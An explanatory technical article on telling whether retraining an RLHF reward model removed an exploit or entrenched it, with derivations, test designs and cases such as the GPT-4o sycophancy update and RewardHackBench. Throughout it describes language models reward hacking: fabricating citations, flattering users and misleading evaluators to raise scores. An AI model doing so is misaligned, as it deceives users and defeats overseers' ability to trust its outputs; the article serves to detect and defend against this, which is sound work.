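# How to tell whether a reward model refresh removed an exploit or entrenched it

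## What a reward model refresh does and how it can turn out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or advice is sound. A second model, the reward model, learns from human judgements to predict which answers people will approve of, and the language model is then trained to earn high scores from it. Because the reward model copies those judgements imperfectly, the language model often finds exploits, which are features that raise its score without improving its answers. A common response is to refresh the reward model by collecting new judgements of the language model's latest answers and retraining on them. This can remove the exploit. But if the people or AI judges who provide the new judgements are also misled by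 the exploit, the retrained reward model will keep rewarding it, and the new data will reinforce it.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual pipeline in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on answers written by people. But good handwritten answers are expensive, and for matters like tone or creativity there is no single correct answer to imitate. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better.

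In the second stage, the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a labeler picks one. In the survey's example, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma", while the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the user prefers the second. Developers train the reward model on many such choices. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number.

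In the third stage, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt (16 in the paper's runs) and subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score. It then makes answers that scored above the mean more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

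Left alone, this process drives the policy towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the policy maximises

average score − τ × KL(policy ‖ starting model),

where τ sets the weight of the penalty. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved. To compute it, take answers that the trained policy writes, find for each the logarithm of how many times likelier it is under the trained policy than under the starting model, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If a starting model fabricated evidence in 10% of its answers, the trained policy does so in 60%, and nothing else has changed, the divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.9), or about 0.75 nats. Real training changes many features at once and can go past 200 nats.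 The figure carries no information about direction, so a policy that has improved and one that has learned to cheat can sit at the same distance from the start.

A reward model learns from answers that an earlier policy wrote. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) explains that optimisation pulls the policy's answers away from that training data, so the reward model has to score text unlike anything it learned from. Its scores also tend to be least reliable at the high end, which is where training pushes the policy. A refresh is meant to correct this. The current policy writes new pairs of answers, labelers compare them, a new reward model trains on the comparisons, and policy training resumes. Developers still have to decide whether to pool the new comparisons with the old ones, and whether to restart the policy from its original version or continue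 from the latest.

Wolf and colleagues found that repeated refreshes help in simulation, but their labeler was a model whose judgments were defined as correct, whereas real labelers can be wrong. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that updating the evaluator is not enough if the policy and evaluator converge on a new, better-hidden form of the same cheating.

### Three rewards

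Suppose a policy that answers research questions has learned to support its answers with fabricated evidence, such as a study that does not exist or a suspiciously exact percentage. This example is based on a real case in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), whose experiments showed RLHF making wrong answers more convincing. There, a policy invented statistics about open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

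Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards that are easy to confuse. The oracle reward reflects what developers want, here a correct answer supported by real evidence. Measuring it takes something like a panel of experts with no time limit, which is too expensive to use throughout training. The human reward reflects what an individual evaluator approves, usually in a few minutes and with shortcuts. The third is the reward used in training, a cheap automatic substitute for the human reward that comes from a reward model in most pipelines.

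Fabricated evidence can earn reward when the reward model's scores differ from what evaluators would approve. For example, the early policy may have seldom cited anything, and the few answers with citations were good and won their comparisons. The reward model then learned to reward citations, real or not, although any labeler shown an invented one would have rejected it. New labels on current outputs fix this. But labelers may instead be approving invented citations because they don't look them up. In that case, the new labels contain the same error as the reward model, and collecting more of them won't fix it.

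### Where the score gap ends up

How this plays out can be worked out from the formula that most reward models use. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a single score has no meaning in isolation. The quantity to watch is a gap. Take an exploit pair, two answers to one prompt that are alike except that one is sound and the other uses the exploit. Let Δ be the fabricated answer's score minus the sound answer's, and let p be the share of labelers who prefer the fabricated one. Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable, which for this pair means minimising the average loss

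L(Δ) = −p ln σ(Δ) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(Δ)).

The derivative with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − p. It reaches zero when the predicted probability equals the labelers' actual share, and solving for the gap gives

Δ = ln(p / (1 − p)),

the log-odds of the labelers' preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) treats this as a standard result for the loss in question. Nothing in the expression depends on which answer is sound.

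If 30% of labelers prefer the fabricated answer, the gap approaches ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85, and fabrication no longer earns extra reward. If 65% prefer it, the gap approaches ln(0.65/0.35) = +0.62. Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of that value more precise. In the 65% case, a 95% interval for the gap runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.0 with 100 independent labels, and from 0.58 to 0.66 with 10,000.

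Suppose the old reward model scored a fabricated answer 2.0 higher than the other answer in the pair, which implies that 88% of labelers will prefer the fabricated one. Only 65% actually do, so the refresh reduces the gap to 0.62. The refreshed model is better by the usual measures, since it predicts the labelers more accurately and its average loss on such pairs falls from 0.83 to 0.65. But both models rank the fabricated answer first, so the policy still gets more reward for fabricating.

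How much more it will fabricate depends on how hard training pushes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known solution to the penalised objective above: the ideal policy gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(β × score), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Here β is the optimisation pressure, equal to 1/τ. If fabricated and sound answers differ in nothing else and the starting model fabricates 10% of the time, the arithmetic gives these exploit rates (the share of answers that use the exploit):

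| Score gap on exploit pairs | Exploit rate at β = 1 | Exploit rate at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| +2.0 (old reward model) | 45% | over 99.9% |
| +0.62 (65% of labelers prefer fabrication) | 17% | 71% |
| −0.85 (30% of labelers prefer fabrication) | 4.5% | 0.2% |

At low pressure the smaller gap looks like a fair success, but at β = 5 most answers are still fabricated, and developers often push harder than that. Wolf and colleagues set the penalty weight at 0.0001, which corresponds to a β of 10,000, although training stops well before it reaches the ideal solution. Some versions of the group algorithm described earlier also divide each answer's advantage by the spread of scores in its group. When the answers in a group differ only in whether they use the exploit, this division removes the size of the gap and leaves only its sign, so a gap of 0.62 trains the policy exactly as hard as a gap of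 2.0.

Shapira and colleagues tested the sign rule on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt containing a mistake, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then sampled several answers per prompt from an ordinary model and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of samples grew, agreement rose on prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average score and fell where correcting answers did. They only selected among finished answers and did not refresh a reward model, but the result is decent evidence that the sign of the gap between the average scores predicts which way behaviour moves.

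The outcome then depends on whether labelers prefer the exploit more or less than half the time, and the findings on cited evidence are worrying. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected some 12,000 votes from users comparing answers by models with web search. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to check whether each cited page supported its claim, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Other things equal, one more unit of irrelevant citation on the study's normalised scale is associated with winning about 57% of votes. The analysis is correlational, and an irrelevant citation is a lesser fault than an invented one, so these figures don't directly give p for fabricated evidence.

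By contrast, users of *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. Whether a refresh corrects an exploit or confirms it could plausibly depend on the pool of labelers.

### Where the derivation is too simple

The log-odds result assumes unlimited labels and a reward model flexible enough to match the labelers' preferences exactly. Shapira and colleagues bound how much an imperfect match can shrink the gap. If the relevant probabilities for both the labelers and the reward model lie between 10% and 90%, an average misfit of 5 percentage points can reduce the gap by at most 0.05/0.09 = 0.56. With a log-odds of 0.62, the gap is still guaranteed to be positive at that misfit, but not at 6 points.

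An average over many fabrications can also mislead. Suppose a policy has ten fabricated answers to a prompt. Labelers prefer nine of them to the sound answer 65% of the time, but the tenth is so clumsy that only one labeler in a thousand prefers it. The average log-odds of preferring a fabrication is then −0.13, which looks like a correction. Yet nine of the ten still outscore the sound answer, and the policy can stop writing the tenth. I expect this pattern to be common with fabricated evidence, since the labels a refresh adds will lower the scores of the forgeries that people notice.

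A refresh can also change the reward model even if every labeler would judge every pair as before. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the labelers' preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward model depends on which policy wrote the answers. A refresh draws its pairs from a new policy, so the gap may shift.

### Four outcomes

A reward model refresh has four main outcomes. To tell them apart, we need to check the score gap on exploit pairs, the new labels on such pairs, and the behaviour of a policy trained against the refreshed model.

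| Outcome | Score gap after the refresh | New labels on exploit pairs | Policy trained against the refreshed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Zero or negative | Mostly favour the sound answer | Does not use the exploit |
| Reduced but still paid | Smaller than before, still positive | May favour either answer | Still gains by using the exploit |
| Entrenched | Positive | Mostly favour the exploit | Still gains by using the exploit |
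| Replaced | Zero or negative for the old exploit | Mostly favour the sound answer | Drops the old exploit and gains reward through a different one |

"Reduced but still paid" describes a change in the gap, not its cause. The fall from 2.0 to 0.62 fits this description, but it is also a case of entrenchment, because 65% of the new labels favor the fabricated answer. A gap can also stay positive for a less harmful reason, which is that old labels are still in the data. Suppose a developer pools 1,000 old comparisons, in which 80% of labelers chose fabrication, with 1,000 new ones in which 30% did. The pooled share is 55%, and the gap falls from 1.39 to 0.20. Fabrication still scores higher, but most of the new labelers are right, and more labels from them will push the gap below zero, whereas in the entrenched case more of the new labels would keep the gap where it is.

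Exploit pairs cannot reveal replacement, because they cover only exploits that somebody has already found. Baldo and colleagues report an example from clinical counselling. Their policy had picked up habits such as opening replies with "Okay", which spread from almost none of its replies to about 60%. They built about 15,000 pairs, each comparing a reply that had none of the known habits with a reply that had at least one. They added these to roughly 30,000 original training examples and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on test comparisons barely moved, from 78.48% to 78.61%. A policy trained against the new model first improved on an outside benchmark of counselling quality, then declined while its reward kept climbing. The habits it exploited were mostly different from the earlier policy's.

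The choice of preferred replies may have contributed. Baldo and colleagues took them only from replies that the original reward model had scored in its top quarter, so the new pairs could have passed on any other errors in that model's scoring.

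## Setting up the comparison before the refresh

To tell whether the refresh removed the exploit or entrenched it, developers need to compare the refreshed reward model with the one it replaced, and the policy's current behaviour with its behaviour before the exploit spread. They need to save the old checkpoints and define the exploit before anyone collects new labels, because training runs overwrite old checkpoints and people's idea of what counted as the exploit tends to shift once they have seen the new scores.

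### What to save and write down

Developers should keep the old reward model runnable and save the comparisons it was trained on. It also helps to train a second copy on those comparisons with a different random seed. Reward model training usually starts from a random output layer, so two models trained on identical data will disagree on some pairs. If the refreshed model differs from the old one no more than the second copy does, the new labels have had little effect.

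Three policy checkpoints are worth saving: the starting model, the last one from before the exploit became common, and the one whose outputs labelers will judge for the refresh. A clean "before" checkpoint can be hard to find. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, but OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.4, in a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It had the habit too, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with the two words. Because a checkpoint can inherit an exploit this way, developers should measure the exploit rate of each one they save.

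The comparison also needs prompts that no labeler has judged and neither the reward model nor the policy has trained on. They should still resemble the prompts the policy trains on. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found that as they rewrote more of the prompts in a reward model test set, the test became steadily worse at predicting how a policy would do after reinforcement learning. (This is a different team from the Wen and colleagues who studied misleading answers.) For fabricated evidence, it makes sense to split the prompts by topic, because a reworded question about open-access publishing is hardly new to a model that learned from the original. Around 2,000 prompts is a reasonable number. If 10% of answers fabricate evidence, one answer to each prompt gives the rate to within 1.3 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for 500 prompts.

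The next step is to define the exploit in writing. In the running example, the definition might cover any answer that cites a nonexistent source or attributes to a real source a finding it does not contain. It should also settle borderline cases, such as a real study cited with the wrong year. Two people can apply the definition separately to a hundred outputs and revise it until they mostly agree. The definition should also list closely related behaviors, which for fabricated studies could include invented expert quotations. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

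Finally, developers should write down the result that would count as removal. They might require that the refreshed model score the sound answer higher on at least 90% of exploit pairs, and that no policy trained against it have a fabrication rate more than 2 percentage points above the rate from before the exploit spread. Two points is about the smallest difference detectable with 2,000 prompts. The right thresholds depend on how much harm the exploit does. Developers should set them early because a smaller but still positive gap can look like success to someone who has spent weeks on the refresh.

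### Two reward models, two policies

Once the refreshed reward model exists, both reward models score two policies' answers to the reserved prompts. The old policy is the checkpoint from before the exploit became common, and the new policy uses the exploit.

| | Answers by the old policy | Answers by the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Old reward model | The baseline | How much reward the policy gained in training, through real improvement and the exploit together |
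| Refreshed reward model | A control: the ranking of ordinary answers should not have changed much | Whether the new policy's answers still earn more than the old policy's |

Scores should be compared within a row, because only differences between scores from the same reward model are meaningful. To compare the size of a rise between rows, developers first have to put the two reward models on one scale, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does with its reward models. One way is to divide each model's scores by the standard deviation of its scores on a fixed set of answers that don't use the exploit.

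Even then the averages can be hard to read. Suppose the old policy fabricates evidence in 10% of its answers and the new policy in 60%. Suppose also that the new policy's answers have genuinely improved, by an amount worth 0.5 points to any of the reward models. With the old policy's sound answers set at zero, the score gaps from the earlier example give these averages:

| Reward model | Old policy | New policy | Rise |
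|---|---|---|---|
| Old (gap of +2.0) | 0.20 | 1.70 | 1.50 |
| Refreshed, exploit entrenched (gap of +0.62) | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Refreshed, exploit corrected (gap of −0.85) | −0.09 | −0.01 | 0.08 |

Both refreshes shrink the rise but leave it positive. The size of the remaining rise doesn't show whether the exploit was removed or entrenched either, because nobody knows in advance how much the answers really improved. The entrenched model would give a rise of 0.31 if the answers hadn't improved at all, and the corrected model would give 0.38 if the improvement were worth 0.8 points.

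Developers can avoid much of this problem by sorting the new policy's answers according to the written definition. For each prompt, they sample several answers and compare the average score of those that fabricate with the average of those that don't. OpenAI traced the goblins similarly, by comparing outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. The Nerdy reward scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Fabricated answers may also differ from sound ones in other ways, such as length, so this comparison isolates the exploit less well than exploit pairs do.

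### Matching the training runs

Scoring saved answers requires no new policy training. A check that takes more compute is to train one policy against the old reward model and another against the refreshed one. The result is informative only if the two runs otherwise match.

The training runs against the old and refreshed reward models should begin from the same checkpoint. In Wolf and colleagues' simulations, policies that continued from the previous round's policy failed to recover once they had overoptimised for a second time, and their average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies that restarted from the original model kept improving. This is partly because long training narrows the range of answers a policy writes. If a policy fabricates 99.9% of the time, only 1.6% of groups of 16 answers contain a sound one, so even a fully corrected reward model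 seldom has a sound answer to favour. A developer who continues from such a policy could wrongly conclude that the refresh failed. A developer could also wrongly conclude that it worked if the new run restarts from the original policy while the old run continued from a later one, because the exploit rate will then fall whether or not the reward model has changed.

Training length matters because a smaller score gap can slow the exploit down without stopping it. Take a toy policy with a single adjustable parameter, the log-odds of fabricating, and ignore the KL penalty. Gradient ascent on the average score raises this parameter at a rate proportional to q(1 − q)Δ, where q is the current exploit rate and Δ is the score gap. The time to reach any given exploit rate is therefore proportional to 1/Δ. With a gap of 0.62, the policy takes 3.2 times as long to reach that rate as with a gap of 2.0,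 but it still reaches it. Razin and colleagues prove a more general result about reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model's scores spread over the answers a policy is likely to write. When the variance is low, training is slow, however accurate the reward model is. If a run against the refreshed model stops at the old run's step count, it may show no exploit only because it hasn't trained for long enough.

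Comparing the runs at equal KL divergence corrects for this. In the toy policy, the divergence depends only on the exploit rate, so both runs would show the same amount of fabrication at the same divergence. Real runs won't match in both length and divergence at a single checkpoint, so developers should save checkpoints regularly and compare the runs both ways. Wolf and colleagues evaluated their policies every 300 steps of a 6,000-step run and grouped the results by divergence. The comparison also has to cover a wide enough range of divergence. In their first round, true quality collapsed only beyond about 200 nats, so a comparison that stopped at 50 would have missed the collapse. Developers should measure both runs' divergence from the same original model, since a run that continues from a later policy has already diverged from that model when it starts.

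The old and refreshed reward models need the same number of random seeds, because the chance of seeing a rare failure rises with the number of runs. If 30% of runs against the refreshed model would go back to fabricating, there is a 34% chance that three runs all come out clean, and a 6% chance that eight do. Razin and colleagues used three runs per reward model, while Wolf and colleagues used eight for nearly every method. Results should also be reported for each run, because an average can hide failures. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from a blend of earlier and later policy weights, the average over seeds improved, but the most overoptimised runs never recovered.

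The reward model's base model has to stay the same too. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, that policies did much worse when the reward model came from a different model lineage than the policy. A developer who moves to a newer base model during the refresh can't tell whether the result came from the new base model or from the rest of the refresh.

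### How a corrected reward model can score worse

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test comparisons on which it agrees with the labels. If the labelers who produced the training labels also produced the test labels, accuracy can favour the wrong model.

Suppose 5% of the comparisons in a test set are exploit pairs, and labelers prefer the exploit in 65% of them. A corrected reward model always prefers the sound answer, so it agrees with the labels on 35% of these pairs. An uncorrected one always prefers the exploit and agrees on 65%. If both agree with the labels on 75% of the other comparisons, then

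corrected model: 0.95 × 75% + 0.05 × 35% = 73.0%

uncorrected model: 0.95 × 75% + 0.05 × 65% = 74.5%.

The corrected model scores 1.5 points lower. In general, if exploit pairs make up a share s of the test set and labelers prefer the exploit with probability p, the corrected model's accuracy is lower by s(2p − 1). A developer who trains several candidates and keeps the most accurate one will tend to select the model that still rewards fabrication.

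If only 30% of labelers preferred the exploit, the corrected model would score 2 points higher. So accuracy on labels from the same people is a fair guide when they can recognize the exploit, but the developer is still trying to find out whether they can. Unchanged accuracy isn't reassuring either, because Baldo and colleagues' clinical reward model kept nearly the same accuracy after retraining while its policy found new habits to exploit. User approval has a similar weakness, since evaluators who accept more wrong answers will also report more satisfaction.

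### Whether accuracy predicts policy quality

The example assumes the test labels are wrong. Several research groups have asked how well accuracy predicts policy quality when the labels are right.

Wen, Lou and colleagues built ten reward models from one 8-billion-parameter language model by randomly flipping different shares of the training labels. They treated each in turn as the true objective and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they measured the copy's accuracy, then optimised a policy against it using either best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with no KL penalty. They scored each policy by its improvement on the true objective, as a fraction of the improvement from optimising that objective directly. The rank correlation between accuracy and this score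 was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, and reward models with similar accuracy often produced very different policies. Random flips are also a mild kind of error, because labelers who fall for an exploit make the same mistake every time, and a policy can learn to take advantage of it.

Razin and colleagues used a strong public reward model as the true objective and trained five reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. The share of training pairs that came from the policy's own answers ranged from none to all across the five. They made a sixth reward model by compressing the true objective's scores without changing any rankings. The table gives four of the six.

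| Reward model | Accuracy on other models' answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Half from the policy | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| None from the policy | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| True rankings, squeezed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. The negative correlations are partly due to the squeezed model, which Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate but slow. They also found that longer training against an imperfect reward model can reverse its early lead, as the policy starts to exploit it. Still, the first and third rows are a warning for anyone checking a refresh, because new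 labels on the current policy's answers can make a reward model better on those answers while its score on a fixed public benchmark drops by 13 points.

*RewardBench 2* provides the best evidence on the other side. Malik and colleagues wrote or collected 1,865 prompts, most of them unreleased questions from real users, and checked that none overlapped with twenty common evaluations. For most prompts, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. They then used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each prompt in seven other evaluations, on subjects such as maths, coding and factual recall. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated with their results on these evaluations at 0.87.

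That is a strong result, but it concerns best-of-n sampling, where the reward model only selects among answers that an ordinary policy has already written. When Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO against 17 of the reward models, the benchmark scores were useful for little beyond identifying poor reward models. Reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 all produced similarly good policies, provided that they shared the policy's lineage and had trained on similar prompts. When either condition failed, reward models with high scores often produced poor policies. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each run, which is sensible for choosing a reward model but hides any decline late in training. The benchmark's correct answers came from verification programs, manual checks and agreement between AI judges, so they did not reproduce the errors of the labelers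 whose judgments trained the reward models.

Later work has not settled the disagreement. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims that its benchmark correlates much better with both best-of-n and PPO results than others do. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights each ranking error by how much it harms training, which usually improves the correlation, but the correlation can still be weak. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that benchmark scores track reward model quality overall, but that susceptibility to exploits matters more. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model pushed the policy towards longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model.

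In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two AI judges that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. The judges' accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. They trained the same starting policy against each judge, and reward climbed steadily in both runs. One policy kept improving on outside tests, while the other collapsed. The judge used to train the policy that collapsed had more often picked the right answer for a bad reason, such as its bullet points. On one benchmark, this happened in 59% of its correct choices, against 40% for the other judge. This explanation is less certain than the difference in outcomes, because the comparison covers only one pair of judges and another AI model assessed their reasons. But a reward model that prefers sound answers for their formatting would do well on ordinary test pairs and still reward bad answers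 that are well formatted.

Together, the studies support using accuracy to discard bad reward models. But a difference of one or two points in accuracy between the old and refreshed models provides almost no information about the exploit, even when the labels are correct.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Routine tests did not catch this behaviour. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed the problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

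In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also noted that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers.

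This update changed the reward signals. OpenAI did not describe retraining an existing reward model on new labels to remove an exploit, so the case is not a plain refresh. The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and the posts don't separate their effects. The tests that OpenAI ran before the launch are still useful to examine. Its offline evaluations, run on fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good, and so did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. But if users reward agreement when they rate answers, they will probably also reward it when they compare two versions of the model, so the A/B tests were poorly suited to detecting agreement that the ratings had encouraged.

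Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and several were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-launch evaluations measured it. The company therefore had to weigh a vague warning against favourable figures, without having agreed what result would stop the launch. It went ahead, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

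## Testing the old and new reward models on exploit pairs

The easiest direct test of a refresh is to score the same exploit pairs with both reward models. It needs no policy training, and 200 pairs require only 800 scores. Nearly all the work is in building the pairs, because each one needs an answer that an expert has checked and a near-copy with one known flaw.

### What to calculate

The gold-preference rate is the share of pairs with a negative score gap, meaning the reward model scores the sound answer higher. Ties count as failures.

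Developers should report both the rate and the average gap, because either can mislead. Suppose the gaps in the running example vary from pair to pair, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5:

| Reward model | Average gap | Gold-preference rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +2.0 | 9% |
| Refreshed, exploit entrenched | +0.62 | 34% |
| Refreshed, exploit corrected | −0.85 | 71% |

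The entrenched model scores the sound answer higher almost four times as often as the old model does, but it still scores fabrication higher on two pairs out of three. The corrected model gives sound answers higher scores on average but misses the 90% threshold suggested earlier. It scores fabrication higher on 29% of its pairs, and a policy could learn to fabricate on prompts like those. With this much variation across pairs, the average gap would have to reach −1.92 for the sound answer to score higher on 90% of them.

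Developers can also count how many pairs went from wrong to right and how many went from right to wrong. A refresh that corrects 60 pairs and breaks 20 raises the rate as much as one that corrects 40 and breaks none. But the 20 broken pairs may have something in common, such as a variant of the exploit that scores higher because of the new labels.

### Building the pairs

The most detailed published example is RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs that Liu, Bo and colleagues introduced in *HARVE* (2026). For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys admitted to the New York bar drafted or revised the questions and sound answers, drawing on model-written examples and existing legal benchmarks. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each sound answer to introduce one flaw while keeping its length and structure. Three US law students, supervised by attorneys, accepted, revised or rejected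 every pair after checking that the question was realistic, the sound answer was correct, and the other answer had only the intended flaw, with no clumsy grammar that would reveal it. The remaining 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an older benchmark of general instructions.

The same steps work for fabricated evidence. An expert writes an answer to one of the reserved prompts and opens every source it cites. An editor replaces one real study with an invented one and changes nothing else. A second expert receives the two answers in random order, looks up the sources, and confirms that the invented study is the only important difference.

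It is hard to limit the difference between two answers to one flaw. In an example pair from Liu and colleagues, a tenant facing eviction asks about possible defences and the procedural steps to take. The flawed answer cites an invented Pennsylvania case, but it also omits most of the procedural advice, such as responding to the court on time. A reward model could score the sound answer higher because it is more complete, regardless of how the invented citation affects the score.

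Editing by rule avoids some of this. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models to rely less on surface features, uses simple substitutions and keeps an edited answer only if it stays close to the original. For fabricated evidence, a rule could replace the authors, title and percentage in a real citation with invented ones in the same format.

Answer lengths need to be compared in tokens, the units of text that the reward model processes. The flawed legal answers in RewardHackBench have on average 1.01 times as many words as the sound ones. But among the training pairs that Liu and colleagues examined, answers with made-up sources were about 36 to 44 tokens longer, depending on the reward model's tokenizer, and answers with extra irrelevant citations were about 28 to 43 tokens longer. If a reward model scores those answers higher, the reason may be the citations or just the extra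 text.

When a language model rewrites only one of the two answers, it can also leave traces of its style in that answer. To address this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a model add a feature such as jargon to an answer, then rewrite the result to remove the feature. They compared the two rewritten versions, so both carried the model's style.

Control pairs help to interpret the results. One set can compare an answer that cites real evidence with an equally correct answer that cites none. If the refreshed model no longer favours the answer with evidence, it may have learned to penalise all citations. Another set can adapt a training technique from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which places two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither response addresses the question, so a reward model that scores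 the one with citations higher is rewarding citations for their own sake.

Finally, developers need to keep the test pairs out of the refresh. Liu and colleagues put 157 of the legal pairs in a training set and 79 in a development set for choosing settings, and kept 548 for the final test. They used the LLMBar pairs only for testing, for a total of 967 test pairs. Splitting by topic is safer than splitting by pair, because two pairs built from the same question share most of their text. Leaving at least one variant of the exploit out of the refresh entirely also shows whether the correction extends beyond the training examples.

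### How public reward models did

RewardHackBench has 13 subcategories in five groups: false or unsupported authority, broken reasoning, sycophancy, answers to the wrong question, and polished writing that hides errors. Liu and colleagues tested eight public reward models on the 967 test pairs. The table gives each model's average, its worst subcategory, and its result on made-up sources, the subcategory closest to the running example.

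| Reward model | Average | Worst subcategory | Made-up sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 (0.6B) | 67.5% | 33.9% (made-up sources) | 33.9% |
| InternLM2-reward (1.8B) | 70.0% | 45.7% (following an altered instruction) | 93.6% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 74.2% | 21.4% (missing caveats) | 43.6% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 82.8% | 65.7% (irrelevant citations) | 85.5% |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 71.0% | 43.5% (hand-written distractors) | 90.3% |
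| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 (8B) | 84.1% | 60.9% (padding with legal jargon) | 85.5% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 (8B) | 71.8% | 40.0% (missing caveats) | 83.9% |
| InternLM2-reward (20B) | 79.9% | 61.4% (missing part of a legal test) | 98.4% |

The average is a poor guide to any one exploit. GRM-Llama-3.2 has a higher average than RM-Mistral, but when one answer in a pair has made-up sources, it usually scores that answer at least as high as the sound one. RM-Mistral usually gets these pairs right. GRM-Llama-3.2's 21.4% comes from pairs in which the flawed answer drops words like "likely" and "generally" and presents an uncertain legal conclusion as settled. Most subcategories have between 46 and 100 test pairs, so a rate near 50% can be off by 10 points or more in either direction.

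The subcategories also differ in how serious the flaw is. An answer padded with legal jargon still reaches the right conclusion, but one that reverses the burden of proof is wrong. Six of the eight models scored the sound answer higher on every burden-of-proof pair, and the other two did so on 89% and 87% of them.

### Reporting each group of exploits separately

Developers should report the gold-preference rate separately for the exploits the refresh was meant to remove, close variants of them, and unrelated exploits. If the rate rises on invented studies but not on invented expert quotations, the policy may switch to inventing quotations. If the rate falls on an unrelated exploit such as sycophancy, the refresh has made that problem worse.

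An average over all the pairs can hide a fall on one type of exploit. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three public reward models on general preference data and tested them on RewardHackBench. The models' overall averages rose by 4.6, 6.0 and 0.6 points, mostly because they got better at rejecting answers to the wrong question, but their scores on sycophancy fell by 2.4, 5.2 and 3.3 points.

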